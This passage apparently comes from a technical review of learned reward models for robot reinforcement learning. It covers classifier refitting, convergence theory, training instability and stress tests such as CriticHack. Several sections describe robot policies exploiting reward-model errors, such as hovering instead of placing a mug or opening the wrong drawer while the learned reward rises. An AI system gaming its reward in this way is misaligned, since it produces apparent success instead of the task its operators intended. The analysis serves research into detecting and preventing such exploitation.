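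The new classifier then has to pass the 92% balanced-accuracy test on a held-out quarter of the labelled images. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when successes are rare. If 1% of the images show success, a classifier that rejects everything is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. EvoHIL makes no update if either the training or the test images are missing one of the two classes.

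Even when a new classifier is accepted, the weights in use move only a tenth of the way toward the new ones. If successive updates all had the same target weights, seven updates would move the classifier in use just over halfway there. The policy may therefore keep earning rewards for several updates from an error it has started to exploit.

The test cannot detect errors in the labels. If the operator never confirms successes on the left side of the coaster, images of those successes count as failures in both training and the test, so a classifier that rejects them will pass.

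### What happens after the scene changes

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested the classifier updates by changing the scene twice during training. As a low-cost SO-101 arm learned to push a sweet and to stow a medicine box, they tracked how well the refitted classifier and the unchanged original each agreed with the operator's confirmations.

| Task | Steps | Scene changes near | Refitted classifier at the end | Original classifier at the end |
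|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a sweet | 40,000 | 12,000 and 26,000 | about 96% | about 46% |
| Stowing a medicine box | 100,000 | 33,000 and 66,000 | about 91% | about 40% |

Agreement here is balanced accuracy, so the original classifier ended up no better than one that rejects every image. The refitted classifier also got worse after each change, falling to about 65% at one point on the stowing task, and then recovered. The researchers think the speed of recovery depends on the difficulty of the scene and on how often the operator confirms success. Until the classifier recovers, the robot learns partly from bad rewards, which stay in the replay buffer.

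The comparison uses the same one-sided labels that EvoHIL trains on, so an unconfirmed success counts as a failure. This is a weakness, but it probably doesn't explain the original classifier's low scores. Success ends an attempt, so unconfirmed successes can make up only a small share of the images labelled as failures. A classifier that still recognised success correctly would agree with nearly all the labels. The original classifier must therefore have been making many real mistakes, unless the operator often confirmed failures as successes by accident.

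The refitted classifier's scores are harder to trust because it may have memorised some of the test images. The researchers calculated each score on up to 256 images drawn at random from everything stored so far, including images the classifier had trained on. The original classifier had no such advantage, so the true gap may be smaller than 50 points. A fairer test would use new images from the latest scene, with someone checking every label.

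Each curve also comes from a single training run, and a second run with another operator might recover faster or slower. The gaps are too large to come from the choice of 256 images. The results are good evidence that a fixed classifier can fail after a scene change, but weaker evidence about how well EvoHIL repairs it.

### How much refitting improves the robot's success

A better classifier matters only if it leads to a better policy. EvoHIL also includes two components unrelated to the classifier. One plans short sequences of actions instead of single movements. The other uses a separate model to change the lighting in recorded images, then trains the policy further on the results. The table shows success rates under changed lighting for HIL-SERL, the full EvoHIL system, and versions of EvoHIL that each lack one component.

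| System | Pushing a sweet | Stowing a medicine box |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 20% | 15% |
| EvoHIL without classifier updates | 70% | 47% |
| EvoHIL without action sequences | 88% | 69% |
| Full EvoHIL | 93% | 73% |

Removing the classifier updates from EvoHIL lowered performance by 23 points on the pushing task and 26 on the stowing task, while removing the action sequences lowered it by only 5 and 4. But most of EvoHIL's gain over HIL-SERL doesn't require refitting, since EvoHIL without classifier updates still beat HIL-SERL by 50 points on the pushing task and 32 on the stowing task.

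The version without classifier updates still trained on relit images, which probably explains much of its lead over HIL-SERL. The robot does not use the reward model after training, so poor performance under new lighting can simply mean that the policy does not recognise the scene. In a separate USB-insertion experiment, the best policy from training on the robot succeeded every time under the original lighting but only half the time under changed lighting. Further training on relit recordings raised its success rate under changed lighting to 100%, with no new robot data or human labels. That result also comes from one run, but it shows that the policy needs to adapt to new lighting even when the reward is correct.

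With unchanged lighting, HIL-SERL, which uses a frozen classifier, and EvoHIL both succeeded in 97% of attempts at pushing the sweet. At the smallest change in lighting, HIL-SERL fell to 37%, while EvoHIL stayed above 83% across the whole range of lighting changes. These results fit the earlier HIL-SERL results, in which frozen classifiers were good enough for 11 policies in fixed scenes.

Each figure for a version with a component removed comes from 30 attempts by one selected policy. Choosing a policy after seeing its results can make it look better than it is. If ten saved policies all have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested 30 times, the best score will average about 91% by chance. In the USB experiment, one version swung between 10% and 80% from one saved policy to the next, so the choice of policy can greatly change the reported figure.

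Zhang, Cheng and colleagues retested the policies in their main comparison, with 60 attempts each. However, they do not document a separate set of attempts for choosing policies, and they warn that selection may have affected the results. Selection might have helped every version equally, leaving the gaps between them unchanged, but checking this would require repeated training runs. The 88% and 69% reported for the version without action sequences can't be exact, because no whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives either figure.

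The evidence that refitting helped on these two tasks is therefore moderately good. It would be stronger if the researchers had trained several policies with and without classifier updates, chosen each policy by the same rule, and tested the chosen policies on new attempts. The results don't show whether refitting would help as much on the other four tasks, which the system performed on a different arm.

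### Updating part of a large reward model

A small classifier for one task is easy to retrain. Some newer systems instead use a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, to score the robot's progress at every step. Such a model may recognise mugs and coasters without new examples, but its scores can be wrong for a particular arm and camera.

*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) describes ARHI, a system that keeps the main network frozen and adjusts the reward during training with small updates. It turns occasional human interventions into a training signal for both the reward model and the policy. On six real-robot tasks, ARHI reduced human effort by 28.0% and the loss of performance under difficult changes in conditions by 47.6%, compared with strong baselines.

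Updating only a small part of the model makes sense when human feedback is scarce, because training fewer parameters reduces the risk of overfitting. But it also limits what the feedback can correct, since a small network that receives only the frozen network's features can't detect differences those features don't capture.

ARHI's results support adapting a pretrained reward to the robot, but they are relative figures for the whole system. They do not show how often the robot succeeded or how much worse the same system would have done with a fixed reward.

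### When the right reward depends on the policy

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison between a reward model they refit and the same model kept fixed. The model takes a task description and a short history of images, and estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed. It learns from the final outcomes of attempts, so nobody has to label the intermediate images.

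At the last step of an attempt, the model's training target is the outcome. At every earlier step, the target is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model gives after also receiving the next image. If half the attempts that reach a certain point move on to a situation with a 90% chance of success and the other half to one with a 10% chance, the correct estimate at that point is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Repeating this update carries information about the outcome back to the start of the attempt. The paper proves that an ideal model trained this way would recover the true probabilities.

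The policy's reward at each step is the estimated probability minus 1. This is never positive, so the policy cannot increase its total reward just by prolonging an attempt, as it could if the reward were the probability itself.

A model that estimates the probability of success needs refitting even if the scene never changes and every label is correct, because that probability depends on the policy. When the mug is halfway to the coaster, an early policy might finish the task 10% of the time and a later one 80% of the time, so an estimate fitted to the early policy would be too low for the later one. A success classifier doesn't have this problem, because whether the mug is on the coaster doesn't depend on which policy pushed it.

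The researchers therefore refit the model periodically on the newest rollouts, in a loop they call RL with Evolving Rewards. The loop can also correct exploitation. If the model scores hovering highly but attempts that hover fail, later refits lower that score. The labels are real outcomes, so successful rollouts don't count as failures, as they can with policy-generated negatives.

On real robots, the loop increased overall success rates by 20% to 26% over the starting policies. In conditions outside the training data, the increase was 35% to 36% over the starting policies and 15% to 20% over training with the fixed reward model. The comparison with the fixed reward model is better evidence for refitting than ARHI's results, because both sides use the same kind of reward model. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting exploited errors and how much from adapting the reward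 model to a more capable policy. The result also depends on a reliable verdict for every attempt, which a system like EvoHIL does not have.

*RoboCoEvo* (2026) gives some idea of how much a change of policy alone can matter. It uses programs, written and revised by an AI agent, to detect a robot's failures and help it recover. In the first round, the programs detected at least 94% of failures. The same programs, unchanged, detected only 54% to 72% of failures by the policy trained in that round. After the agent revised them using the new failures, detection returned to its earlier level. These programs are not visual reward models, so the figures may not carry over, but the likely cause does. Training tends to remove the failures that the old programs handled well, so the remaining ones are harder for those programs to detect.

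## Why the loop may not settle

Each refit changes the reward, which changes the policy, which then produces new images to correct. Nothing guarantees that these changes will stop, or that the robot will be doing its task if they do. Some theorems guarantee a good result, but they assume conditions that a robot learning from camera images doesn't meet. Engineers therefore rely on methods that slow or limit the changes, few of which they have tested separately.

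### Three meanings of convergence

Convergence could mean that the reward model stops changing, that the policy stops changing, or that the policy does the intended task. The user cares about the task, but a stable reward model and a stable policy don't guarantee success at it.

A frozen reward model doesn't change, and a policy trained against it can settle permanently on holding the mug above the coaster. Training with refitting can still end the same way if a mug on the coaster and one held just above it look the same on camera.

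Safeguards can also block updates that the reward model still needs. EvoHIL uses a new classifier only if its balanced accuracy exceeds 92%. Suppose the policy has learned to earn reward by hovering, and each new classifier stops rewarding this but reaches only 90% because it misjudges some other images. The old classifier then stays in use, and hovering keeps earning reward.

Conversely, the robot can do the task reliably while the reward model is still changing. As successes make up more of the rollouts, an ideal classifier's score for success drifts towards 0.5. This drift need not hurt the robot's performance, as long as success still gets a higher reward than anything else it could do.

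### How a policy can cycle between errors

In an invented example, two kinds of failure look like success. In look-alike A, the arm hovers over the coaster, and in look-alike B, the mug stands just beside it. The classifier initially scores A at 0.9, B at 0.8 and true success at 0.7. In each round, the policy learns to produce the highest-scoring outcome. If that outcome is a failure, refitting lowers its score to 0.1. For simplicity, the score of success stays at 0.7.

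The result depends on which rollouts the refit uses. The table is based on the assumption that a look-alike regains its old score when the training data no longer contains images of it.

| Round | Scores of A and B, latest rollouts only | Policy produces | Scores of A and B, all rollouts kept | Policy produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | A | 0.9 and 0.8 | A |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.8 | B | 0.1 and 0.8 | B |
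| 3 | 0.9 and 0.1 | A | 0.1 and 0.1 | Success |
| 4 | 0.1 and 0.8 | B | 0.1 and 0.1 | Success |

If each refit uses only the latest rollouts, the policy alternates between A and B forever, even though every refit corrects a real error. Keeping all the rollouts lets the policy reach success in the third round and stay there.

If the buffer holds only the last two rounds, the policy succeeds in round 3, but the new images push those of A out of the buffer. A's score then returns to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. One policy in three does the task, so a person who tests the policy after every round could save a good one. If the refit uses only the latest rollouts, no round produces a good policy.

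In real training, correcting the score for hovering at one height probably lowers it at other heights too, so one refit may remove many errors. But a refit may also raise the score of some other failure and create a new look-alike. The example can't show how often robots get stuck in cycles, but it explains one advantage of drawing negatives from the whole replay buffer, as Singh and colleagues' version of VICE does.

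### Why a changing reward misleads the critic

The critic estimates future reward, so every refit changes what it should predict. Suppose the buffer holds 900 rollouts that end in hovering, each stored with a reward of 1, and a refit then corrects the reward model so that hovering gets 0. After 100 new hovering rollouts, the average stored reward for hovering is still 0.9.

If a real success takes 23 steps longer than hovering and γ is 0.97, the success is worth about half of what hovering seemed to be worth before the refit. The robot would have to hover about 900 more times before the average value of hovering fell below that of success.

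Rewriting the 900 stored rewards removes this delay, but the critic still takes time to catch up. To keep training steady, many systems compute the critic's targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic. In EvoHIL, each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic, so closing half the gap between them takes about 138 updates. In Singh and colleagues' system, each update moves the copy 5% of the way, so this takes about 14. If refits come too quickly, the critic may still be learning one version of the reward when the next replaces it.

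### Rewriting old rewards or keeping them

Lee and colleagues rewrite old rewards in PEBBLE because learning from stored experience can become unstable when its rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model. In EvoHIL, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues leave old rewards unchanged to keep the history stable, and make the classifier change more slowly instead. They also prevent the classifier's predictions from altering the record of past attempts.

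The better choice depends largely on whether the new reward model is more accurate on old images. In PEBBLE's simulations the scene stays the same, so a model fitted to more answers should usually score old clips more accurately too. EvoHIL must handle scene changes. A classifier that has adapted to new lighting may do worse on images taken under the old lighting, and rewriting the rewards for those images would then replace correct values with wrong ones.

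Rewriting would also be more complicated in EvoHIL. Some of its stored rewards record successes that the operator confirmed, and a full rewrite would replace those confirmations with the classifier's predictions. Because a success ends the attempt, the system would have to change both the reward and the end-of-attempt marker if a later classifier rejected a stored success.

Keeping old rewards also preserves any mistakes in them. EvoHIL's buffer holds 200,000 steps, and the two studies of its classifier ran for only 40,000 and 100,000 steps, so rewards from before the first scene change probably stayed in the buffer until the end.

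No experiment appears to compare rewriting old rewards with keeping them and slowing changes to the reward model in the same system. Lee and colleagues found that rewriting helped a simulated four-legged robot, but they compared it with keeping the old rewards without slowing the reward model. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested EvoHIL without any classifier updates, but that test doesn't show how EvoHIL would perform with rewritten rewards. A compromise would be to rewrite only the rewards the classifier assigned and keep those the operator confirmed, but neither paper tests this.

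### What the convergence theorems assume

The theorems closest to this loop concern GAIL, which learns from complete expert demonstrations. In its general form, it looks for a policy π and a reward r that solve

min over π, max over r: V(expert, r) − V(π, r) − ψ(r)

Here V is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and ψ is a penalty on extreme rewards. Training the reward model widens the gap between the expert and the policy, and training the policy narrows it.

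In *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) explain that theory can generally guarantee only that training reaches a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help. Hovering could be such a point if every slight change to the movement lowered the reward. They add that a training method may find the best policy for a fixed reward and still fail when reward updates alternate with policy updates.

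Guan and colleagues prove that four versions of GAIL do reach the best achievable policy, under these main conditions:

- The numbers of possible states and actions are finite.
- The objective is strongly concave in the reward model's parameters, which means that it curves downwards in every direction from a single peak.
- The effect of the starting state fades quickly, whichever policy is running.
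- The reward changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

Even then, halving the remaining error takes about 4 to 16 times as many samples, depending on the version.

Deep networks that take images as input don't fit these conditions well. Three of the four versions store a separate probability for every action in every state. An 84-by-84-pixel colour image has 21,168 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images is finite but far too large for such a table.

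Strong concavity is a more basic problem. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so a deep network usually has many equally good settings instead of a single peak. A strong enough penalty ψ could create a single peak, but it would restrict the rewards the model can learn. It would also weaken the guarantee, because Guan and colleagues' theorem allows a gap between the expert and the policy that grows with the penalty.

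Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, prove convergence for actual neural networks, but only for extremely wide two-layer ones. The main error term shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of training rounds, while the required width grows at least as fast as T⁶. Halving that term therefore takes four times as many rounds and a network about 4,000 times as wide.

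Their theorem also requires every policy during training to visit the expert's states and actions often enough. In the mug task, the expert's states include the mug resting on the coaster, which a policy that only hovers never reaches. Such a policy breaks the condition, so the guarantee does not apply in the case where it would be most useful.

The guarantee is also limited to a mixture of the policies from all T rounds, which picks one at random before each attempt and follows it throughout. An engineer would normally deploy the last policy instead, or the one that did best in tests. The guarantee doesn't apply to the last policy by itself. If the expert always succeeds and a mixture of 1,000 policies succeeds 99% of the time, ten of those policies could fail every time, including the last one.

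*On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves convergence for linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Pushing a mug isn't linear in this way, because moving the gripper has no effect on the mug until they touch. The paper presents its result as a small step towards understanding the instability of imitation learning.

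Even if all these conditions held, the theorems would compare the policy with the expert only on rewards the model can express. If the camera can't capture the gap under the mug, a policy that holds the mug in the air could match the expert on all of those rewards.

### Why a small reward error can cause a large loss

Low average error in the reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose a model gives the correct yes-or-no reward for 99.9% of test images, an average error of 0.001, and its only error is scoring images of the arm hovering as successes. If 90% of a policy's images show such hovering and the rest show ordinary failures, its average predicted reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 0.

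The average error on the test set does limit the reward lost by choosing the policy the model scores highest, if no policy produces any kind of image much more often than the test set contains it. Let ε be the average error, and let C be the largest ratio of how often a policy produces a kind of image to how often it appears in the test set. The model's estimate of any policy's average reward is then wrong by at most Cε. The estimate could be Cε too high for the top-scoring policy and Cε too low for the best one, so the top-scoring policy's true average reward is at most 2Cε below the best policy's.

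In the example, hovering makes up 0.1% of the test images and 90% of the policy's images, so C is at least 900. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1 per image, the model could make at most one error in 18,000 images.

Adding the latest rollouts to the training data makes hovering more common in that data, which lowers the ratio for the current policy. But the next policy may produce a different kind of image that is still rare in the data, so a low error in one round is only weak evidence of a low error in the next.

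### What theory promises for preference queries

Theorems on preference queries usually bound regret, the total true reward that the learner loses over all its rollouts compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rollouts, the average loss per rollout shrinks towards zero. The policies would then do the intended task well on average, even if the reward model never stopped changing.

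*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) presents an algorithm that limits both the regret and the number of questions. The algorithm compares a rollout from the latest policy with one from the previous policy. It draws random reward models centred on the best fit to the answers so far and requests a human answer only when the models' predictions about the two rollouts differ enough.

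Taking one of the two rollouts from an older policy makes them less likely to be too similar to compare. This wouldn't help if the previous policy also hovered. The older clip would then have to come from an even earlier policy.

Wu and Sun's main guarantee assumes that the true reward and the effects of actions are both linear in a fixed set of state and action features known in advance. A deep network instead learns its features from images, and they can change at every refit. Wu and Sun's second algorithm allows nonlinear models, but it depends on Bayesian updates that large networks can only approximate.

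The main guarantee also weakens quickly as rollouts get longer. If people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each of H steps earns between 0 and 1, the regret limit grows with a power of

κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H)

This is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 5 × 10²¹ for 50. The numbers are so large because people almost always prefer a much better rollout, so their answers reveal little about how much better it is.

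More recent theory tries to avoid this dependence. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) introduces a finer measure of a problem's difficulty and concludes that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward. However, it studies bandits, where a choice does not affect the next situation, whereas a robot's movement does.

*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) proves a regret bound that depends on the eluder dimension rather than on the number of states or actions. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones can still be wrong about the next. If a network can memorise any label for any image, it can be wrong about every new image, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

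*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that many existing reinforcement learning algorithms can use preferences with little extra computation. Its concrete results cover problems small enough to write out as a table and larger problems with similarly restricted structure. Wu and Sun add that many earlier preference algorithms with strong guarantees can't be run in practice, even on table-sized problems.

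### How unstable training is in practice

In Singh and colleagues' simulations, results varied greatly from seed to seed with VICE and RAQ, but much less with VICE-RAQ by the end of training. Combining confirmed successes with policy-generated negatives therefore seems to make training more reliable, at least on the three simulated tasks.

The paper tests 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates after every 1,000 steps of policy training, and 10 worked well in nearly every case. Too few updates would leave the classifier's errors uncorrected for longer, while too many could let it memorise the success examples. The paper doesn't report how badly the other settings did, so it is unclear how sensitive the method is to this choice.

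Practice is also far from the theory of Guan and colleagues, which assumes that the reward model trains almost to its best setting before every policy update. At ten updates per 1,000 steps, the classifier would receive only about 60 updates during the 6,200 steps of the real mug-pushing task.

Training can be unstable even when the reward doesn't change. In EvoHIL's USB-insertion experiment, a policy's success rate swung between 10% and 80% as it trained further on fixed recordings with fixed rewards. Its success rate under the original lighting also fell to 30% late in training.

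Zhang, Cheng and colleagues reduced this instability with anchors, extra loss terms that keep the new networks close to saved copies on examples of expert behaviour. With anchors, success under the original lighting stayed at 77% or higher after about 8,000 updates. The best anchored policy succeeded in every test under both kinds of lighting, compared with 77% under the original lighting and 67% under the changed lighting without anchors. These results come from single training runs, but the swings in success are too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts.

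Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar problem on real robots. They trained a policy with rewards from a separate eight-billion-parameter model, which they apparently left unchanged. Success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, but they describe training as often unstable. If the robot went too long without a success, the policy quickly deteriorated and almost never recovered.

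One reason the loop may not settle is a software mismatch unrelated to the reward. Zhai and colleagues used one program to run the policy quickly and another to train it. With identical weights, the two programs gave the same action different probabilities, with ratios between 0.4 and 1.8. The training method ignores data when this ratio is too far from 1, so about 60% of the data was unusable until they recomputed the probabilities with the training program.

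A policy can keep changing even when refitting isn't at fault. One way to check is to freeze the reward model for a while and continue training the policy. If the policy still keeps changing, the problem probably lies in the policy, the critic or the data.

### Methods for steadying the loop

Human help can stop a policy from collapsing. Zhai and colleagues tried three kinds: training on stored demonstrations, restarting the robot from positions where it often failed, and adding new demonstrations of the difficult parts. Average final success was 88% without help and between 93% and 98% with it. But each single-task success rate comes from only ten attempts, and on the rice-scooping task success fell from 100% to 70% with stored demonstrations. The results are clearer evidence that human help speeds up learning than that it improves the final policy.

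Other methods make the reward itself smoother. One is mixup, which mostly helped in Singh and colleagues' simulations. Another is a gradient penalty, which adds a term to the classifier's loss that grows when a small change in the image causes a large change in the score. Singh and colleagues didn't test a gradient penalty.

Averaging the classifier's weights slowly, as EvoHIL does, limits sudden changes in the score, but a yes-or-no reward can still jump. If the score of a hovering image falls from 0.97 to 0.96 and then to 0.94, the second drop takes it below EvoHIL's threshold of 0.95, and the reward changes from yes to no.

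An acceptance test, such as EvoHIL's threshold of 92% balanced accuracy, can keep a badly trained classifier out of use. But a classifier can pass this test and still accept many failures, because balanced accuracy gives equal weight to successes and failures. For example, a classifier that recognises every success but wrongly accepts 15% of failures scores 92.5%. A separate limit on false positives would guard against this better, particularly if the test images included the latest high-scoring failures.

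Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested the averaging, the acceptance test and the penalty for departing from the original classifier only as parts of one adaptive reward system, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

Freezing the reward model gives the critic a fixed target but makes any remaining false positive permanent. Frozen classifiers worked on robots in HIL-SERL but failed for Singh and colleagues. A system could instead refit the classifier early on and freeze it once people stop finding false positives among its highest-scoring images. It would then need a way to resume refitting if the camera, lighting or objects changed.

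## Stress tests of large reward models that are never refitted

A frozen reward model is safer if few false positives remain when the policy starts training. Several groups have therefore trained large, general reward models on videos of many robots and tasks, then frozen them so that nobody has to collect labels for a new task. Policies trained against such models have improved greatly on real robots. But in October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported in *CriticHack* that a robot trained with either of two such models also learned to open the wrong drawer, even as its success rate rose.

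### Making failures from recordings of success

Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so they contain few failures for reward models to learn from. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turned recorded successes into examples of failure.

The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no success if the instruction is to clean the pot. Language and vision models write the new instructions and discard those that don't fit the video. The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, for example before the pepper reaches the pot.

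The researchers added real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on tasks they choose themselves. They used about 45,000 scored examples to train two vision-language models, with four and eight billion parameters, to score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, relied partly on comparisons. It is hard to say how far a failed attempt had got at each moment, but easy to say that it went worse than a success. Their four-billion-parameter model, Robometer, therefore learns to predict which of two videos better follows an instruction. The pairs come from three sources:

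- a better and a worse attempt at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards

Robometer also estimates the robot's progress and the probability of success at each frame. In a demonstration with T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T. Most failed attempts have no progress target, so the model learns from them only through comparisons. The training data contains more than a million recordings, from 21 kinds of robot and from people.

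### Results on real robots

Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not been trained on. Each run started from the same policy and lasted 6,000 steps, using one of three rewards: scores from RoboReward's larger model, scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (a Google model built for robotics), or a person's judgement of each attempt.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
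|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts. That is enough to show that RoboReward improved the policy, but the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward's smaller model on another arm, using both without further training. The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. In about 40 minutes of practice, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on top, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

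The reward model also determined when an attempt counted as a success and should end. RoboReward made 45 false positives and recognised 6 successes. Robometer made no false positives and recognised 18 successes. Many of RoboReward's errors were top scores for attempts in which the robot had moved something other than the bowl.

The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues trained it to score finished attempts, but this test had it judge unfinished ones repeatedly. If a model wrongly accepts 1% of unfinished attempts at each check, and its errors are independent, 100 checks will end 63% of attempts too soon. But Robometer passed the same test without a false positive, and that result is a strong argument for freezing the reward model.

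*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also keeps its reward models fixed while the policy trains. The models learn from the time order of successful recordings, treating later frames as closer to the goal. In simulation, a policy trained with their rewards outperformed one trained by imitation. On four real tasks, the researchers used the models' progress scores to weight the recorded examples that the policy imitated, and success improved on all four. This is a mild test of the reward, because a policy that copies recorded actions has little chance to find the model's errors.

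### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* gives the policy that chance and checks the result independently. In its main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The reward model sees only eight video frames and the instruction.

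The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained against a learned reward. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each resulting policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
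|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| How far the middle drawer opened, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs behind these figures. With three more runs per reward included, these failures were 8.3 points more common with Robometer than with the simulator's reward, a difference that would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 cases. The policy, task and training method were the same, so this is strong evidence that the reward caused the increase.

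Robometer's published procedure rewards progress and ends an attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Training with it also raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points, while success rose by only 5.7 points. In a related set of drawer attempts, the 0.6 threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. Robometer's lack of false positives in the bowl task therefore does not generalize to other scenes.

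The researchers also ran the trained policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, in 120 attempts per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's reward. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. The experiment shows that the increase in wrong-object failures transfers to a real arm, but because all the training took place in simulation, it doesn't show what would happen if the policies were trained on the arm itself.

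### How a good accuracy figure hid the problem

AUROC, a standard measure of a reward model, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

Those attempts included 424 failures, of which 72 were wrong-object failures. The other 352 mostly made little progress, and Robometer easily ranked successes above them, with an AUROC of 0.914. Between successes and wrong-object failures, it was only 0.539. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

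(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Average accuracy stays high even if the model can't tell which drawer the robot opened, because most of the failures being averaged are easy to recognize. This is also an exception to what Lee and colleagues found in simulation, where reward models with lower average error on held-out videos generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Average accuracy can help predict how much the success rate will rise without revealing that a particular failure will become more common too.

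To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer gave every kind of drawer attempt a score below 0.02. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. The model detected that a drawer was being opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer slightly higher than the right one, at 4.91 versus 4.83 out of 5.

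### Which outcomes training makes more common

Training methods often penalise a policy for moving far from its starting behaviour. For a common form of this penalty, the best possible policy has a simple formula:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation.

Suppose a robot has to put a blue mug on a coaster and a red mug stands nearby. In this invented example, 20 of 100 attempts place the blue mug and score 0.7, 10 place the red one, and 70 do little and score 0.1. The table shows the percentage of attempts that place each mug after optimisation when placing the red mug scores 0.6 and when it scores 0.8.

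| β | Blue mug (red scores 0.6) | Red mug (scores 0.6) | Blue mug (red scores 0.8) | Red mug (scores 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 17% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 21% | 50% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 15% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 6% | 21% | 79% |

At β = 0.5, for example, the blue mug has a weight of 20 × e^1.4 = 81, the red mug at 0.6 has a weight of 10 × e^1.2 = 33, and the remaining attempts have a weight of 70 × e^0.2 = 85. Dividing each weight by the total of about 200 gives the shares.

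At first, the red mug becomes more common even when it scores lower than the blue one, because both replace attempts that score 0.1. Strong optimisation eventually removes the error if the blue mug scores highest, but if the red mug does, success rises to 50% and then collapses.

Under weak optimisation, an outcome's share grows exactly when its score is above the average for all attempts. With k = 1/β, the logarithm of the new share is the logarithm of the old share plus k times the outcome's score, minus a term that makes all the shares add up to 1. At k = 0, the slope of this expression is the outcome's score minus the average score of all attempts. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32, so both shares should grow at first.

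The later collapse also occurred, in a restricted version of the drawer experiment where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steer its movements. In one run, training on Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and cut successes from 12 to 4.

The formula predicts the size of a change less well. For the main drawer experiment, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the actual increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, about twice the actual gain. The formula can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already shows, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

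### Predicting the error before training

A wrong-object failure sometimes competes with only some of the other outcomes. In the second task, the arm had to stack the target, a bright red cube, on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking one cube more often meant stacking the other less often. The important comparison was therefore between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

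When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, regardless of which cube it was. The researchers recorded a prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
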